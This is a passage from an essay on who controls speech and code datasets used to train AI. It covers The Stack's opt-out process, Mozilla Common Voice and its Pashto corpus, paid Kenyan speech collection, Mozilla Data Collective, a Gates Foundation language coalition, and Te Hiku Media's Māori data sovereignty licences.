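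People who contribute to shared projects cannot withdraw their own contributions. In *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*, a contributor to the operating system NixOS objected to its inclusion in the dataset but needed the project's administrators to make the request. Another user asked why anyone who felt that way would contribute under the MIT licence, which lets everyone reuse the code. This reply is legally strong but says less about what contributors want, since many of them, like Reddit's users, agreed to the terms before such models existed.

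BigCode was also slow to process later removal requests. It had planned to update The Stack every three months. The release notes in a later copy of the dataset show that version 1.2 reflected requests made by 9 February 2023, and that the next update, version 1.3, reflected those made before 29 July 2026. BigCode released version 2 in between, with its own removals, but developers went on using the older data. *EngGPT2*, published in March 2026, describes a language model trained partly on StarCoder's data, which reflected requests only up to February 2023. A programmer who asked to leave The Stack in March 2023 could therefore have had her code in a new model three years later, when version 1.2 was still the latest in its series.

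### Choosing sources or leaving afterwards

BigScience gave participants more influence over the model than BigCode did. Speakers could add or reject material before training, while a programmer who withdraws from The Stack can only remove her own code. Withdrawing doesn't help if, for example, she thinks the corpus has too little code from software for blind users.

BigCode gave authors more protection than BigScience did. Programmers could withdraw their repositories without persuading anyone, but journalists usually had no such right when a BigScience participant nominated their newspaper. BigScience's active members came close to partnership by Arnstein's standard, but the authors had no part in the decisions. BigCode also had open working groups, but it generally expected members to have a professional research background, which excluded most hobbyists whose code it used.

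A project could combine the two approaches. Speakers could choose the sources, the hosts could notify the authors they can reach, and people could have several months to object before training starts, compared with at most 19 days in BigCode's first round.

A common objection to opt-outs, including BigCode's, is that most of the people affected never hear of them. If one affected programmer in a thousand had heard of the lookup tool, the 44 early withdrawals could mean that 44,000 people wanted to withdraw their code. But there may have been very few others who wanted to, since the people who had heard of the tool may have been the ones who cared most.

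In early 2023, BigCode consulted 50 people through interviews and workshops. Most were from North America and Europe, and their roles included researcher, software engineer and community manager. Most felt neutral or positive about the use of their permissively licensed code, and none of those interviewed wanted to withdraw. This suggests that the low number of withdrawals was not entirely due to ignorance, but people who attend workshops on data rights are a poor sample of GitHub's users.

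Defenders of BigCode rightly reply that people can't object to a use they can't discover, so a searchable corpus has to come first. OpenAI did not publish the code it used to train Codex, its early code-writing model, so programmers could not check whether theirs was included. But a search page only helps people who visit it. BigCode knew the account name behind every repository, so it could have tried to contact the owners.

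### What became of these practices by 2026

Hugging Face kept the lookup and removal process but loosened the rule on licences. The Stack's third version has a training set of about 4.9 trillion tokens from 173 million repositories, with code up to August 2025. According to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, this version excludes files under non-permissive licences but keeps files with no detected licence, which the first version had left out. Publishing code without a licence generally gives nobody permission to reuse it, so these programmers have agreed to less than those who chose a permissive licence. In *Legal issue(s)*, valknight had already objected that version 2 included an unlicensed project. Hugging Face replied with a link to the removal form, which applied only to the next version.

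Developers can still choose to be stricter, because Hugging Face's *stack-v3-full* lists the licences found for each file. In version 3, an author's code may also stay in the training set after she withdraws her repository. When several files are nearly identical, the set keeps the one from the most popular repository, which may belong to someone else.

The Common Pile took a stricter approach to licences. Nikhil Kandpal, Brian Lester, Colin Raffel and colleagues released this corpus in June 2025. It contains eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on it, which performed about as well as Meta's first two Llama models of the same size. Those Llama models were already old, but the result shows that developers can build a useful model without unlicensed text. The Common Pile still relies on licences instead of asking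 the people who wrote the text. For example, it includes answers from Stack Overflow because their licence allows it, even if the programmers who wrote them object.

Speakers have also continued to help with filters. In the FineWeb-C project, Hugging Face invited volunteers to rate pages from FineWeb2, its multilingual web corpus, for educational value and to flag unusable ones. It aimed for 1,000 ratings per language, enough to start training a quality filter. Volunteers can teach such a filter what counts as educational in their language, but Hugging Face had already collected the pages and chosen educational value as the criterion. Speakers who would rather keep jokes and family stories cannot express that preference in the ratings.

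Few developers have opened the early stages of their work as much as BigScience did. For *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 developers from 14 open model projects and found that collaboration tends to be selective and concentrated early on, and broadens after release. There are exceptions, such as Marin, a newer project that conducts its research in public from the start. Since developers choose the pretraining corpus early, most outsiders arrive too late to influence it, though they can still adapt the model.

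## Common Voice and the donation of recorded speech

Volunteers on Common Voice, Mozilla's speech project, make the corpus themselves by reading sentences aloud, whereas BigScience's participants mostly chose among texts that other people had written. The volunteers know they are contributing and influence which languages and sentences the corpus contains, but they have had much less say over what happens to the recordings afterwards.

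### From a sentence to a usable clip

One sentence in the Pashto dataset translates roughly as "Malaysia is a land of rain and green trees." Ardila, Branson and colleagues (2019), in *Common Voice*, describe the route such a sentence takes:

1. A volunteer submits the sentence. Software checks its length and looks for digits and foreign letters.
2. Up to three other volunteers review it, and two of them must approve it.
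3. Someone reads it aloud into a phone or computer, producing a clip a few seconds long.
4. Other volunteers listen and vote on whether the clip matches the sentence. Two votes in favour make it valid and two against make it invalid, so a third listener settles a split.
5. Mozilla releases the valid clips for training and testing. It also releases clips that are still short of votes, in a separate group.

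A clip in which the reader skipped a word would teach a speech recogniser to match speech with the wrong text. Developers can still use unreviewed clips for an earlier stage of training that doesn't need transcripts. Readers can choose to give their age, gender and accent. No reader appears in both the training and test sets, so a test score reflects how well a model handles new voices.

The checks on sentences are imperfect. One of the five randomly chosen sentences in the March 2026 datasheet for Pashto from Common Voice (2026), "Shakib has 58 pens", has its number in digits, so the text used to train a model does not spell out the words the reader said. Volunteers also gave Facebook as the source of 7,180 approved sentences. Some may have been quoting their own posts, but any who were not donated other people's writing.

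### How a language gets in

In 2019, before recording in a language could start, Common Voice required a translation of its website, which then had 610 pieces of text, and at least 5,000 sentences to read. Volunteers proposed translations, and moderators for the language accepted or rejected them. If the language had more than 500,000 Wikipedia articles, software extracted its initial set of sentences from Wikipedia, using rules that the language's volunteers had supplied.

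*Pashto Common Voice* (Rahman and Rehman, 2026) reports that the team translated more than 1,200 pieces of text and started with 1,053 sentences, so the threshold had probably fallen by 2023. The team then extracted about 27,000 sentences from Pashto Wikipedia, but only about 5,000 passed review. Standard Arabic and Persian keyboards lack eight Pashto consonants, and people typing informally often drop them or substitute other letters, which may lead readers to mispronounce the words. One volunteer therefore supplied sentences for the four consonants that people drop most often.

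Markl and McNulty (2022), in *Language technology practitioners as language managers*, found that Mozilla had no top-down policy for selecting Common Voice's languages. Volunteers could request any language they wanted, so Mozilla did not have to choose languages such as Pashto itself. Markl and McNulty contrast this with companies that choose languages based on their market. A former Apple researcher recalled asking in 2015 why African American English was not a priority for Siri and being told that Apple products were "for the premium market".

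Leaving the choice to volunteers favours languages whose speakers have spare time, internet access and someone to organise them. It also lets the volunteers who take part define the categories. In 2022, people recording English could choose "Scottish English" or "England English" as an accent, but Americans had only a broad "US English", and African American English was not an option. Mozilla's own recogniser, trained on Common Voice, made more errors with African American English than with mainstream American English. The corpus's labels did not identify speakers of African American English, so nobody could have used it to detect this disparity. Mozilla was drafting a new accent policy with volunteers at the time.

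### Growth and the backlog

Mozilla launched Common Voice in English in July 2017 and opened it to other languages in June 2018. The project passed 28,000 hours of recorded speech with its June 2023 release, the first to include Pashto.

| Date | Hours recorded | Hours validated | Share validated | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,508 | 2,019 | 81% | 38 |
| June 2023 | 28,117 | 18,651 | 66% | 112 |
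| September 2024 | 32,584 | 21,593 | 66% | 131 |
| September 2025 | 35,921 | 24,600 | 68% | 286 |
| December 2025 | 38,932 | 25,886 | 66% | 289 |

The number of languages in Common Voice grew much faster than the amount of speech. The corpus had 131 languages in September 2024 and added 155 over the next year. It grew by 3,337 hours in that time, so even if all the added speech were in the new languages, those languages would average under 22 hours each.

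The June 2026 release added 598 hours of read speech. According to Common Voice's *Release live*, about 25% of the read recordings and about 40% of the recordings in a newer collection of spontaneous speech still needed votes. Large languages have backlogs too. By March 2026, volunteers had validated 86% of the Catalan recordings but only 26% of the Spanish ones.

### Pashto's rise from 1.49 hours

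More than 60 million people speak Pashto, mainly in Afghanistan and Pakistan. The Pashto dataset began as one of the smallest on Common Voice and is now larger than the English one.

| Release | Hours recorded | Hours validated | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1.49 | 1.27 | 5 |
| December 2024 | 115.13 | 64.36 | 1,231 |
| September 2025 | 147.07 | 82.33 | 1,483 |
| December 2025 | 2,768.70 | 975.89 | 6,654 |
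| March 2026 | 5,313.64 | 3,041.86 | 8,239 |

The dataset grew in two bursts. In March 2024 it had nine speakers. An organiser then arranged coverage by two journalists at the Pashto service of Voice of America, the US government's international broadcaster, and by June there were 971 speakers. Rahman and Rehman attribute the increase to the broadcasts, which is reasonable because nothing on the platform had changed. By mid-2025 recruitment had nearly stopped.

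The second burst is harder to explain. According to Common Voice's *Release live* (2025), Pashto speakers added about 2,620 hours between September and December 2025, 87% of the total gain across all languages. Rahman and Rehman's history ends just before this. *From Scarcity to Scale* (Jahani, Dawodi and Baktash, 2026) measures the surge but doesn't explain it. Common Voice congratulated Pashto speakers on their campaign. It was also offering some contributors honoraria for data collection and outreach, as it announced in *Datasets, a Public API and more coming in 2025* (2025), but neither Rahman and Rehman's history nor *From Scarcity to Scale* mentions such payments for Pashto.

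Whatever the cause, the average speaker now records far more than before. The March 2026 datasheets for Pashto, English, Catalan and Spanish allow a comparison:

| Language | Hours recorded | Speakers | Average per speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pashto | 5,314 | 8,239 | 39 minutes |
| Catalan | 3,891 | 36,911 | 6 minutes |
| English | 3,766 | 99,724 | 2 minutes |
| Spanish | 2,275 | 26,896 | 5 minutes |

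### The Gini coefficient

An average of 39 minutes could mean that everyone recorded about that much, or that a few people recorded nearly everything. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, distinguishes the two. It is 0 when everyone contributes equally and approaches 1 when one person out of many contributes everything.

To calculate it, line up the speakers from the fewest clips to the most. Let *L*(*p*) be the share of all clips that came from the bottom share *p* of speakers. Then

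*G* = 1 − 2 ∫₀¹ *L*(*p*) d*p*

Suppose ten volunteers record 100 clips. Nine record one each and the tenth records 91, so the bottom 90% of speakers supply 9% of the clips. The area under the Lorenz curve *L*(*p*) is ½ × 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.0405 for the nine plus 0.1 × (0.09 + 1)/2 = 0.0545 for the tenth, which totals 0.095. The Gini coefficient *G* is therefore 1 − 2 × 0.095 = 0.81.

Jahani and colleagues calculated a Gini coefficient of 0.941 for Pashto in December 2025. The value would be the same if about 390 of the 6,654 speakers had recorded equal amounts and the rest had recorded nothing. The calculation covers only validated clips, about a third of the recorded hours, so it partly reflects whose clips reviewers had checked.

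The later datasheet also suggests that a small number of speakers recorded most of the clips. It attributes 62.7% of all clips to 275 speakers labelled female, though elsewhere it reports only 138 speakers who gave any gender. Even if 275 is correct, these speakers recorded an average of about 11,000 clips each, or 12 hours of speech.

Training a recogniser on this corpus exposes it repeatedly to the same voices, rooms and microphones, so more hours from the same readers would add less variety than the total hours imply. The clips are spread more evenly across sentences, with the most-read 36% of sentences accounting for half of the validated clips.

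Reviewing may also be concentrated. Between December 2025 and March 2026, the number of valid Pashto clips rose by about 2.1 million. At two votes each, that is roughly 4,600 hours of listening, or 50 hours a day. The published files show how many votes each clip received but not who cast them, so outsiders cannot check how many people did this work.

### Older voices and missing labels

Speakers in their twenties and thirties recorded 79% of the Pashto clips in the December release. People aged 60 or over recorded less than 0.1%, about two and a half hours out of 2,769. Three months later the dataset had almost doubled, but the datasheet listed only eight speakers in their sixties and two in their seventies.

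Age affects the pitch, pace and quality of a voice, so a recogniser trained mostly on young adults may mishear older ones. This may not show up in an ordinary test. If a model gets 50% of words wrong for older people and 10% wrong for everyone else, and older people make up 0.1% of the test, its overall error rate is 10.04%.

In December, 58% of clips were labelled female, 0.3% were labelled male, and nearly all the rest had no gender label. Jahani and colleagues listened to 300 unlabelled clips and thought many of the voices sounded male. A recogniser can still learn from those voices, since it trains on the sound and the sentence. But developers can't use the labels to check whether it works equally well for men and women, or to select a balanced training set.

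Even a few hours of recorded speech can greatly improve a speech recogniser. Rahman and Rehman used a MacBook to train Whisper Base, a small recogniser from OpenAI, on 4,693 Pashto clips, about six hours of audio. Its word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript, fell from 93.5% early in training to 13.4% by the end. The test used read sentences, which are easier to recognise than conversation. Since six hours helped this much, recordings of older people or of ordinary conversation would probably improve Pashto recognition more than another thousand hours from the same readers.

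### A paid, recruited sample in Kenya

Instead of waiting for volunteers, a project can recruit people to fit quotas and pay them. Wanzare, Amol and colleagues (2026) did this in *AfriVoices-KE* for five languages spoken in Kenya: Dholuo, Kikuyu, Kalenjin, Maasai and Somali. They collected 3,005 hours of speech from about 4,700 people. Local mobilisers, often respected community figures, found the contributors, who recorded themselves with a phone app built for the project.

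More than three quarters of the speech is unscripted. Contributors answered a question or described a picture for up to 90 seconds, and native speakers transcribed the recordings, marking places where the speaker switched languages. Unscripted speech captures hesitations and language switching that reading aloud leaves out. But reviewers rejected 6% to 17% of unscripted recordings as unusable, depending on the language, compared with 1.5% to 5% of scripted ones.

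The quotas worked better for gender than for age:

| Group | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 50% | 40.6% |
| Men | 50% | 48.2% |
| Aged 18 to 29 | At least 15% | 39.3% |
| Aged over 40 | At least 45% | 5.2% |
| Age unknown | | 39.5% |

The project would have missed its target for contributors over 40 even if everyone of unknown age had been over 40. Nearly two thirds of contributors had a college or university education, and the app didn't run reliably on older budget phones. Still, the project has gender data for 89% of its contributors, while Common Voice has it for 1.7% of its Pashto speakers. Contributors gave about 39 minutes each on average, the same as for Pashto in 2026. Wanzare and colleagues do not report a Gini coefficient, so the two datasets may still differ in how evenly people contributed.

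Contributors earned 2,000 Kenyan shillings, about $16, for each hour of speech that passed review. At that rate, paying contributors for the whole dataset cost about $48,000, excluding transcription, travel and staff. In the project's trials, contributors had to read 800 to 1,000 sentences to produce an hour of approved speech, but an hour of raw recording contained only about 350. Earning $16 could therefore take between two and three hours of recording.

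Payment also created a privacy problem, because the project needed people's ID and phone numbers to pay them and many were uneasy about giving these. It stored recordings under separate numbers and used the personal details only for payments. Common Voice asks for much less personal information, which protects its volunteers but leaves researchers knowing little about them.

The project team decided what people would talk about. It allotted 40% of the data to farming and food because it expected farming services to use the recognisers. A contributor could choose a prompt but had no vote on that share.

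### Objections to CC0

Common Voice releases recordings under CC0, which means contributors give up copyright and anyone may use the material for any purpose. A company can put the recordings into a paid product without crediting or paying the speakers. According to SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla Data Collective seeks to build AI's data economy around trust* (2026), communities that had contributed enthusiastically began asking who benefits when a few large, opaque AI companies absorb open datasets. Some still preferred open licences, while others wanted more control or payment. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, refused open licences for its recordings.

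CC0 also permits many uses beyond those organisers usually mention when they ask people to contribute. One organiser, quoted in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, asked Pashto speakers to read at least ten sentences a day to improve a Pashto speech recogniser. On Facebook, the campaign said the technology would help people who were blind, disabled or unable to read. Volunteers who contributed for those reasons also gave up any copyright claim against an advertiser or surveillance company that used their recordings.

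The case for CC0 is that speakers and small developers can use the recordings as freely as large companies can. Rahman and Rehman did not have to negotiate with anyone before training their recogniser on a laptop. Developers have also used Common Voice for a chatbot that helps women in the Democratic Republic of Congo understand their land rights. A fee or approval process might have stopped projects like these before it stopped a large company.

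Common Voice now attaches conditions to its downloads. The Pashto datasheet forbids users to identify speakers or share the dataset, even though CC0 imposes no such limits. These rules can bind people who accept them when downloading, but they would be much harder to enforce against someone who gets a copy elsewhere.

Another option is to release data under different licences. In December 2025 Common Voice offered two Dholuo datasets, one under CC0 and the other, which Wanzare had supervised, under the Nwulite Obodo licence. That licence was designed in Africa to let data creators ask more of users in rich countries than of users in developing ones.

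### Mozilla Data Collective

In November 2025, Mozilla launched Mozilla Data Collective, a platform where organisations upload datasets and set the terms of use. They can share openly, require credit, restrict use to research or to certain regions, or ask for payment. People now download Common Voice there too (Common Voice, 2025), though most of the recordings remain under CC0. Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Data Collective redefines how AI data Is created, shared* (2025) presents the platform as an alternative to the choice of "open or closed".

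By May 2026 it was a separate British company with more than 190 organisations and 600 datasets, according to the Mozilla Foundation (2026), which had committed up to $10 million. It is still a Mozilla subsidiary. Uploaders can now require people to request access and can approve each request before the download opens. The payment system had not yet launched in June. Under the published plan, an uploader who charges $1,000 would receive the full amount, and the buyer would pay the platform another $50.

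Approval gives an uploader power because it comes before the user has a copy. After that, the uploader depends on the contract and on technical measures such as watermarks. If a user trains a model in breach of the terms, the uploader has to discover the breach and then afford a lawyer.

### Who speaks for the speakers

In practice, the uploader controls the data, although Mozilla describes the platform as giving that control to communities. The uploader may be a village association, a university or a company. If a language institute records 300 people and sells the dataset, the institute sets the price and decides who may buy it. The speakers have only the rights the institute agreed to when it recorded them, plus any legal protections.

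The platform vets organisations and rejects copyrighted material that the uploader has no right to share. These checks can establish that the institute has the right to distribute the recordings, but not that the speakers would approve of the buyer. Mozilla's announcements mention no duty to share the fee with the speakers or to ask them about later sales. Similarly, BigScience participants nominated newspapers without consulting the journalists.

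Asking "the community" would not always settle the matter because, as Markl and McNulty point out, speakers may disagree about which accent or writing system a speech recogniser should use, or whether their language should be in one at all. Rather than decide alone, an uploader could still let speakers elect a committee to approve buyers, promise speakers a share of any income, and tell them who had downloaded their recordings. The platform could require such arrangements, or at least show buyers which datasets have them.

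### The Gates Foundation's language coalition

On 21 September 2026 the Gates Foundation announced a coalition of 60 signatories that aims, within five years, to enable 3.4 billion people who speak languages poorly served by AI to use it in their own language and voice. A week earlier the foundation had warned that if a pregnant Malawian woman said her water had broken, a model might translate this as "thrown away water".

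Signatories include Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation, Mozilla Data Collective and Masakhane, along with government bodies, funders and one individual, Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia. In Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026), they commit to work in four areas:

- building shared language data under open licences
- measuring progress
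- turning the data into tools that any developer can use
- reaching people in ways that protect privacy, consent and data sovereignty, the claim of a community to govern data that it made or that describes it

The goal does not set a maximum error rate for tools whose users count towards the 3.4 billion. A speech recogniser that fails most older speakers could therefore help meet the goal, unless the coalition's benchmarks test accuracy by age.

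Some members were already collecting speech on a much larger scale than Common Voice. Google funds Project Vaani, which aims to record more than 150,000 hours of speech across every district of India, with local partners in the field. That is nearly four times what Common Voice had in December 2025.

The coalition has not settled how it will make decisions. Pollard (2026), in *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets*, reports that a secretariat will track each member's commitments and that the foundation may nudge members to fill gaps. The members plan to work out the structure over the following year. One member, the Coalition on Digital Impact (CODI, 2026), already has requests for the others. It calls on developers to test their systems in less-served languages and on platforms to open access to smaller organisations and language communities.

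The coalition's joint statement, the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, promises local ownership, training and support for local research, "enabling communities to lead". It does not yet give speakers any defined power, such as seats, votes or a veto. Some signatories, such as Masakhane, grew out of communities of African researchers, but they cannot speak for everyone whose voice the coalition hopes to record.

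The pledges of open licences and data sovereignty may also conflict. A community that wants to charge for its recordings, or to refuse some users, could not put them in the open collection. Companies do not face the same choice, because under the statement members are asked to open only "non-proprietary data". Google could therefore keep its customers' voice recordings private and still honour the commitment.

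## Te Hiku Media and Māori control of language data

Te Hiku Media is a Māori broadcaster owned by five iwi (tribes) and based in Kaitaia, in the far north of New Zealand. It has built speech recognition for te reo Māori, the Māori language, from recordings it holds. Te Hiku decides who may use its data and for what, and keeps control of the models, whereas Common Voice releases its recordings under CC0.

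Te Hiku's caution comes partly from the language's history. According to the Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022), an 1867 law required schools to teach Māori children only in English, and some schools beat pupils who spoke te reo. The share of Māori who spoke it later fell from 90% to 12% within a generation. When companies such as Duolingo began seeking Māori recordings, Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, objected that outsiders would sell the language back to the people who had lost it.

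### Ten days of recordings and thirty years of radio

Te Hiku has recorded elders since it began broadcasting in 1990. It wanted to publish transcripts of their interviews, but few people knew the language well enough to write them. A speech recogniser could have helped, but training one normally requires the kind of transcripts Te Hiku lacked. The team therefore asked people to read prepared sentences aloud, which learners can do even if they can't transcribe an elder's speech.

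Te Hiku offered $5,000 to the community group that submitted the most recordings, and contacted every group it could find, including dance troupes and canoe-racing teams. In ten days, about 2,500 people made some 200,000 recordings totalling 310 hours, an average of about seven minutes per person. One educator, Te Mihinga Komene, recorded 4,000 phrases. She said that people trusted Te Hiku because it promised to look after their audio and leave ownership with them.

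*Fit for our purpose, not yours*, by Duncan, Leoni and colleagues, reports that the campaign eventually produced nearly 400 hours of audio. Te Hiku used this to train its first speech recogniser, building on Mozilla's open-source software. It could also draw on 3,500 hours of partly labelled audio from native speakers, according to the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Staff now transcribe recordings from the archive, and a senior language expert checks each transcript. By 2024 the training data had grown to about 5,000 hours, including some English because many speakers switch between the two languages.

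Language experts can also stop a model's release. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) describes a new version that made fewer errors overall but had trouble with northern speech. Many northerners pronounce "wh" as "h", so *whakamua* ("ahead") sounds like *hakamua*. Earlier versions handled this, but the new one sometimes wrote *haka mua*, which means nothing. The team suspected that adding 930 hours of English had caused the model to write every "h" sound as "h". They delayed the release until adding about 90 hours of regional speech and more than 500 hours of synthetic bilingual speech fixed the problem. A developer that looked only at the average error rate would have released the new version even though it worked less well for the people it was meant to serve.

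### Who measured the accuracy

The Pulitzer Center gives the first model's accuracy as 86%. Te Hiku's researchers report that the word error rate has fallen from 27% in the first version to 10%. An accuracy of 86% would normally mean an error rate of about 14%, so the two figures for the first model probably come from different tests. Speech read aloud is easier to recognise than the interviews and conversations that make up most of Te Hiku's test. NVIDIA, the chipmaker whose software Te Hiku uses, gives a later accuracy figure of 92% in Lee's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*.

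Te Hiku built its own test because it found the usual one, FLEURS, too poor to use:

| | Te Hiku's test | FLEURS in te reo Māori |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 37 | 4 |
| Different sentences | 4,588 | 421 |
| Source | Mostly interviews and conversation | Translated Wikipedia sentences, read aloud |

Duncan and colleagues found grammatical mistakes in the FLEURS sentences and judged that two of the four speakers pronounced Māori poorly. As Te Hiku's model improved on the speech of elders born before 1930, it got worse on FLEURS. The team attributes this to the lack of native speakers in FLEURS. That is plausible, but the model may also have become more specialised in the speech of the far north, which Te Hiku's test over-represents.

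Te Hiku keeps the test private to protect the community's control of it. This also stops developers from training on the answers, but it prevents outsiders from checking the 10% figure. Other archives could provide an independent check. In 2024 a sound archive began trying the tool on its own material (University of Auckland's *Putting te reo artificial intelligence to the test* (2024)), and the public broadcaster RNZ included a review of how the tools handle dialects in its collaboration with Te Hiku. Te Hiku also accepted RNZ's ban on any reuse of its recordings that the two had not agreed on, which is the kind of condition Te Hiku sets for others.

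### Guardianship and the Kaitiakitanga Licence

*Kaitiakitanga* means guardianship. In *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022), Te Hiku describes itself as the guardian (*kaitiaki*) of its recordings rather than their owner. A guardian has duties to the speakers, their ancestors and their descendants, so holding a recording does not give Te Hiku the right to sell it. Any benefit should go back to the people the data came from.

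The Kaitiakitanga Licence applies this idea to data and software. Te Hiku has written a version for each of its tools:

| Tool | Guardian of what users put in | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Papa Reo, which lets other software use Te Hiku's language tools | The user | No surveillance, tracking, mining of Māori data or building of Māori corpora |
| Kaituhi, which transcribes recordings | The user | No building of Māori datasets or language models |
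| Rongo, an app for practising pronunciation | Te Hiku, if the user chooses to share | Te Hiku may use shared recordings to improve its models and for Māori-led research |

Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* lets users offer their data to improve the service but does not require it. Rongo processes recordings on the user's phone, and Te Hiku Media receives no data unless the user shares it. Most commercial services collect data unless the user finds the setting to turn collection off.

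Te Hiku does not release its recordings openly. It considers each request under *tikanga*, or Māori custom, and expects users to respect Māori values, use the recordings only as the speakers agreed, and pass benefits back. Outsiders can also request access, but according to Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022), Indigenous communities and those supporting them take priority because the team is too small to answer everyone. A Cook Islands researcher, for example, used the te reo data to help train a speech recogniser for a related language, which reached roughly 70% accuracy with only tens of hours of new recordings.

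The five iwi have trustees at Te Hiku, and a meeting of elders and other native speakers set its direction in 2013. In Arnstein's terms, the iwi have something close to citizen control of the corpus. But the recording campaign included speakers from around the country, and a contributor from a southern iwi has no iwi trustee there to take a complaint to. Taiuru (2021), in *Māori Data Sovereignty Licences*, points out that no single body represents all Māori and that most iwi do not elect their representatives. Taiuru therefore adapted Te Hiku's licence so that each family, tribe or organisation could be guardian of its own data. These versions let anyone reuse the data but prohibit its sale or other commercial use.

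### Whether Te Hiku can enforce its terms

Te Hiku's best protection is keeping the recordings and models itself. Developers send audio to Papa Reo and get results back, so Te Hiku can cut off anyone who breaks the rules. According to *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024), developers must also sign a legally binding agreement before they get access.

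Some terms would be easier to enforce than others. A court could decide whether a company had used Papa Reo to build a Māori corpus. It would have more difficulty enforcing the ban on anything inconsistent with the principles of Māori data sovereignty, because Māori organisations phrase those principles differently. Te Hiku would also have to discover the breach. If a customer transcribed 1,000 hours of talk radio and trained a recogniser on the transcripts, Te Hiku might see only that the account was heavily used.

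The agreement does not bind people who never signed it, and Te Hiku has little other legal recourse against them. Kukutai notes that New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law and that its Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy rights. According to University of Waikato guidelines (2024), the UN declaration on Indigenous rights does not provide a direct means of enforcement either. Copyright may help if someone copies Te Hiku's own broadcasts, but not if they copy te reo Māori that other people have put online.

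### The dispute over Whisper

OpenAI used such material to train Whisper, the speech recogniser it released in September 2022. *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) reports that Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of web audio, including 1,381 hours of te reo Māori. That is 0.2% of the total, but more than four times what Te Hiku's volunteers recorded in ten days. The real amount may be smaller, because OpenAI relied on software to identify languages and acknowledged that most of the "Welsh" audio in its translation data was actually English.

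Four members of Te Hiku's team responded in *OpenAI’s Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). In a passage quoted by Willison (2023), they ask where the developers of such systems got Indigenous data, who gave them access to it, and who gave them the right to make something from it and release the result openly. To Te Hiku, the open release made matters worse, because OpenAI had given away something it had no authority to give and could not take back. Many programmers would instead count the release in Whisper's favour, since anyone can use the model for free.

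In OpenAI's defence, the audio was already public, and some of the speakers had presumably published it to help people learn the language. But they had not necessarily agreed to let a company train software on it. OpenAI has not published a list of the recordings, so speakers cannot find out whether it used theirs.

In mmitchell's *Māori language governance & removal*, a Hugging Face user proposed that OpenAI work with Māori to clarify how it could use their data, and retrain and re-release Whisper without the Māori language. Retraining would respect the objection but would also take the tool away from any Māori who found it useful.

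Te Hiku's team also tried fine-tuning Whisper on its own recordings, which sharply reduced the error rate. The team said it would not use such a model, giving up a better tool rather than building on data it thought OpenAI had no right to use.

### Whether to withhold recordings

The main argument for contributing is that people talk to the devices they already own, and will use English if their phones understand only English. Kevin Scannell, a computer scientist who works on Irish, told the Pulitzer Center that a website which reads text aloud is not the same as having the language on everyone's phone. Jones accepted that Te Hiku would eventually have to work with large technology companies. Te reo has only about 71,000 highly proficient speakers, and 84% of the members of Te Hiku's five iwi live outside the far north, where they have fewer chances to hear its dialect.

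Jones has argued against accepting poor tools, telling Scoop that harming a language can be "worse than doing nothing at all". This is a good reason to reject a recogniser that gets half the words wrong, but a weaker reason to withhold recordings, because such a recogniser needs good recordings to improve.

The argument from control is stronger. Te Hiku can share the archive later, but it cannot take back a copy once it has shared one. After a company has trained on the elders' interviews, it no longer needs Te Hiku's permission, and Te Hiku has nothing left to bargain with. The Māori technologist Amber Craig made a similar point about bargaining power in November 2026, warning that constantly giving data to companies takes its value away from the community (Hill, 2026, *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge*).

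By 2026 ChatGPT and Claude could write fluent te reo Māori without Te Hiku's consent. Withholding the archive had neither kept the language out of general models nor left them useless at it, so both sides' predictions now look too simple. The models write the standard form that schools teach. Te Hiku's choice still matters for dialects and the speech of elders, which are much scarcer online. Sharing the archive would let companies imitate the elders without asking anyone, but if Te Hiku withholds it, general models may spread the standard form at the expense of these other varieties.

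Te Hiku has options between sharing its archive and withholding it. A phone company could send Māori speech to Papa Reo instead of training its own recogniser, or Te Hiku could run companies' models on its private test and publish the scores. Neither requires Te Hiku to hand over recordings. However, companies may not want to depend on a small broadcaster, and a poor score would only matter to a company that cared about its Māori-speaking customers. Withholding the archive for now still seems reasonable because Te Hiku can reverse that decision, but some learners go without a better tool in the meantime.

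### CARE and two African licences

Te Hiku's approach fits the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019. The alliance wrote them to complement the FAIR principles, under which scientists try to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A dataset can meet all the FAIR principles even if the people it describes never agreed to its release. The CARE principles cover who benefits from data and who has authority over it, but they are not a contract, and an organisation can endorse them without giving up any power to make decisions.

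Kukutai describes labels that communities can attach to particular data to show, for example, that they have conditions for consent or are open to commercial use. Three iwi have applied them to a national biodiversity database. The related labels for traditional knowledge have no legal force, so, like CC Signals, they mainly help people who already want to comply.

Two African licences put similar aims into legal terms. Legal scholars including Chijioke Okorie of the University of Pretoria developed the Nwulite Obodo licence, which Wanzare used for a Dholuo speech dataset. Jenalea Rajab and colleagues introduced the Esethu licence in 2025 with a dataset of recorded speech in isiXhosa, a South African language.

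| Licence | Who gets easier terms | What others have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Kaitiakitanga | Indigenous communities, whose requests come first | Persuade Te Hiku that their use fits Māori values |
| Nwulite Obodo | Users in African and other developing countries | Give something back to the community |
| Esethu | African organisations | Pay for commercial use, which funds more data collection |

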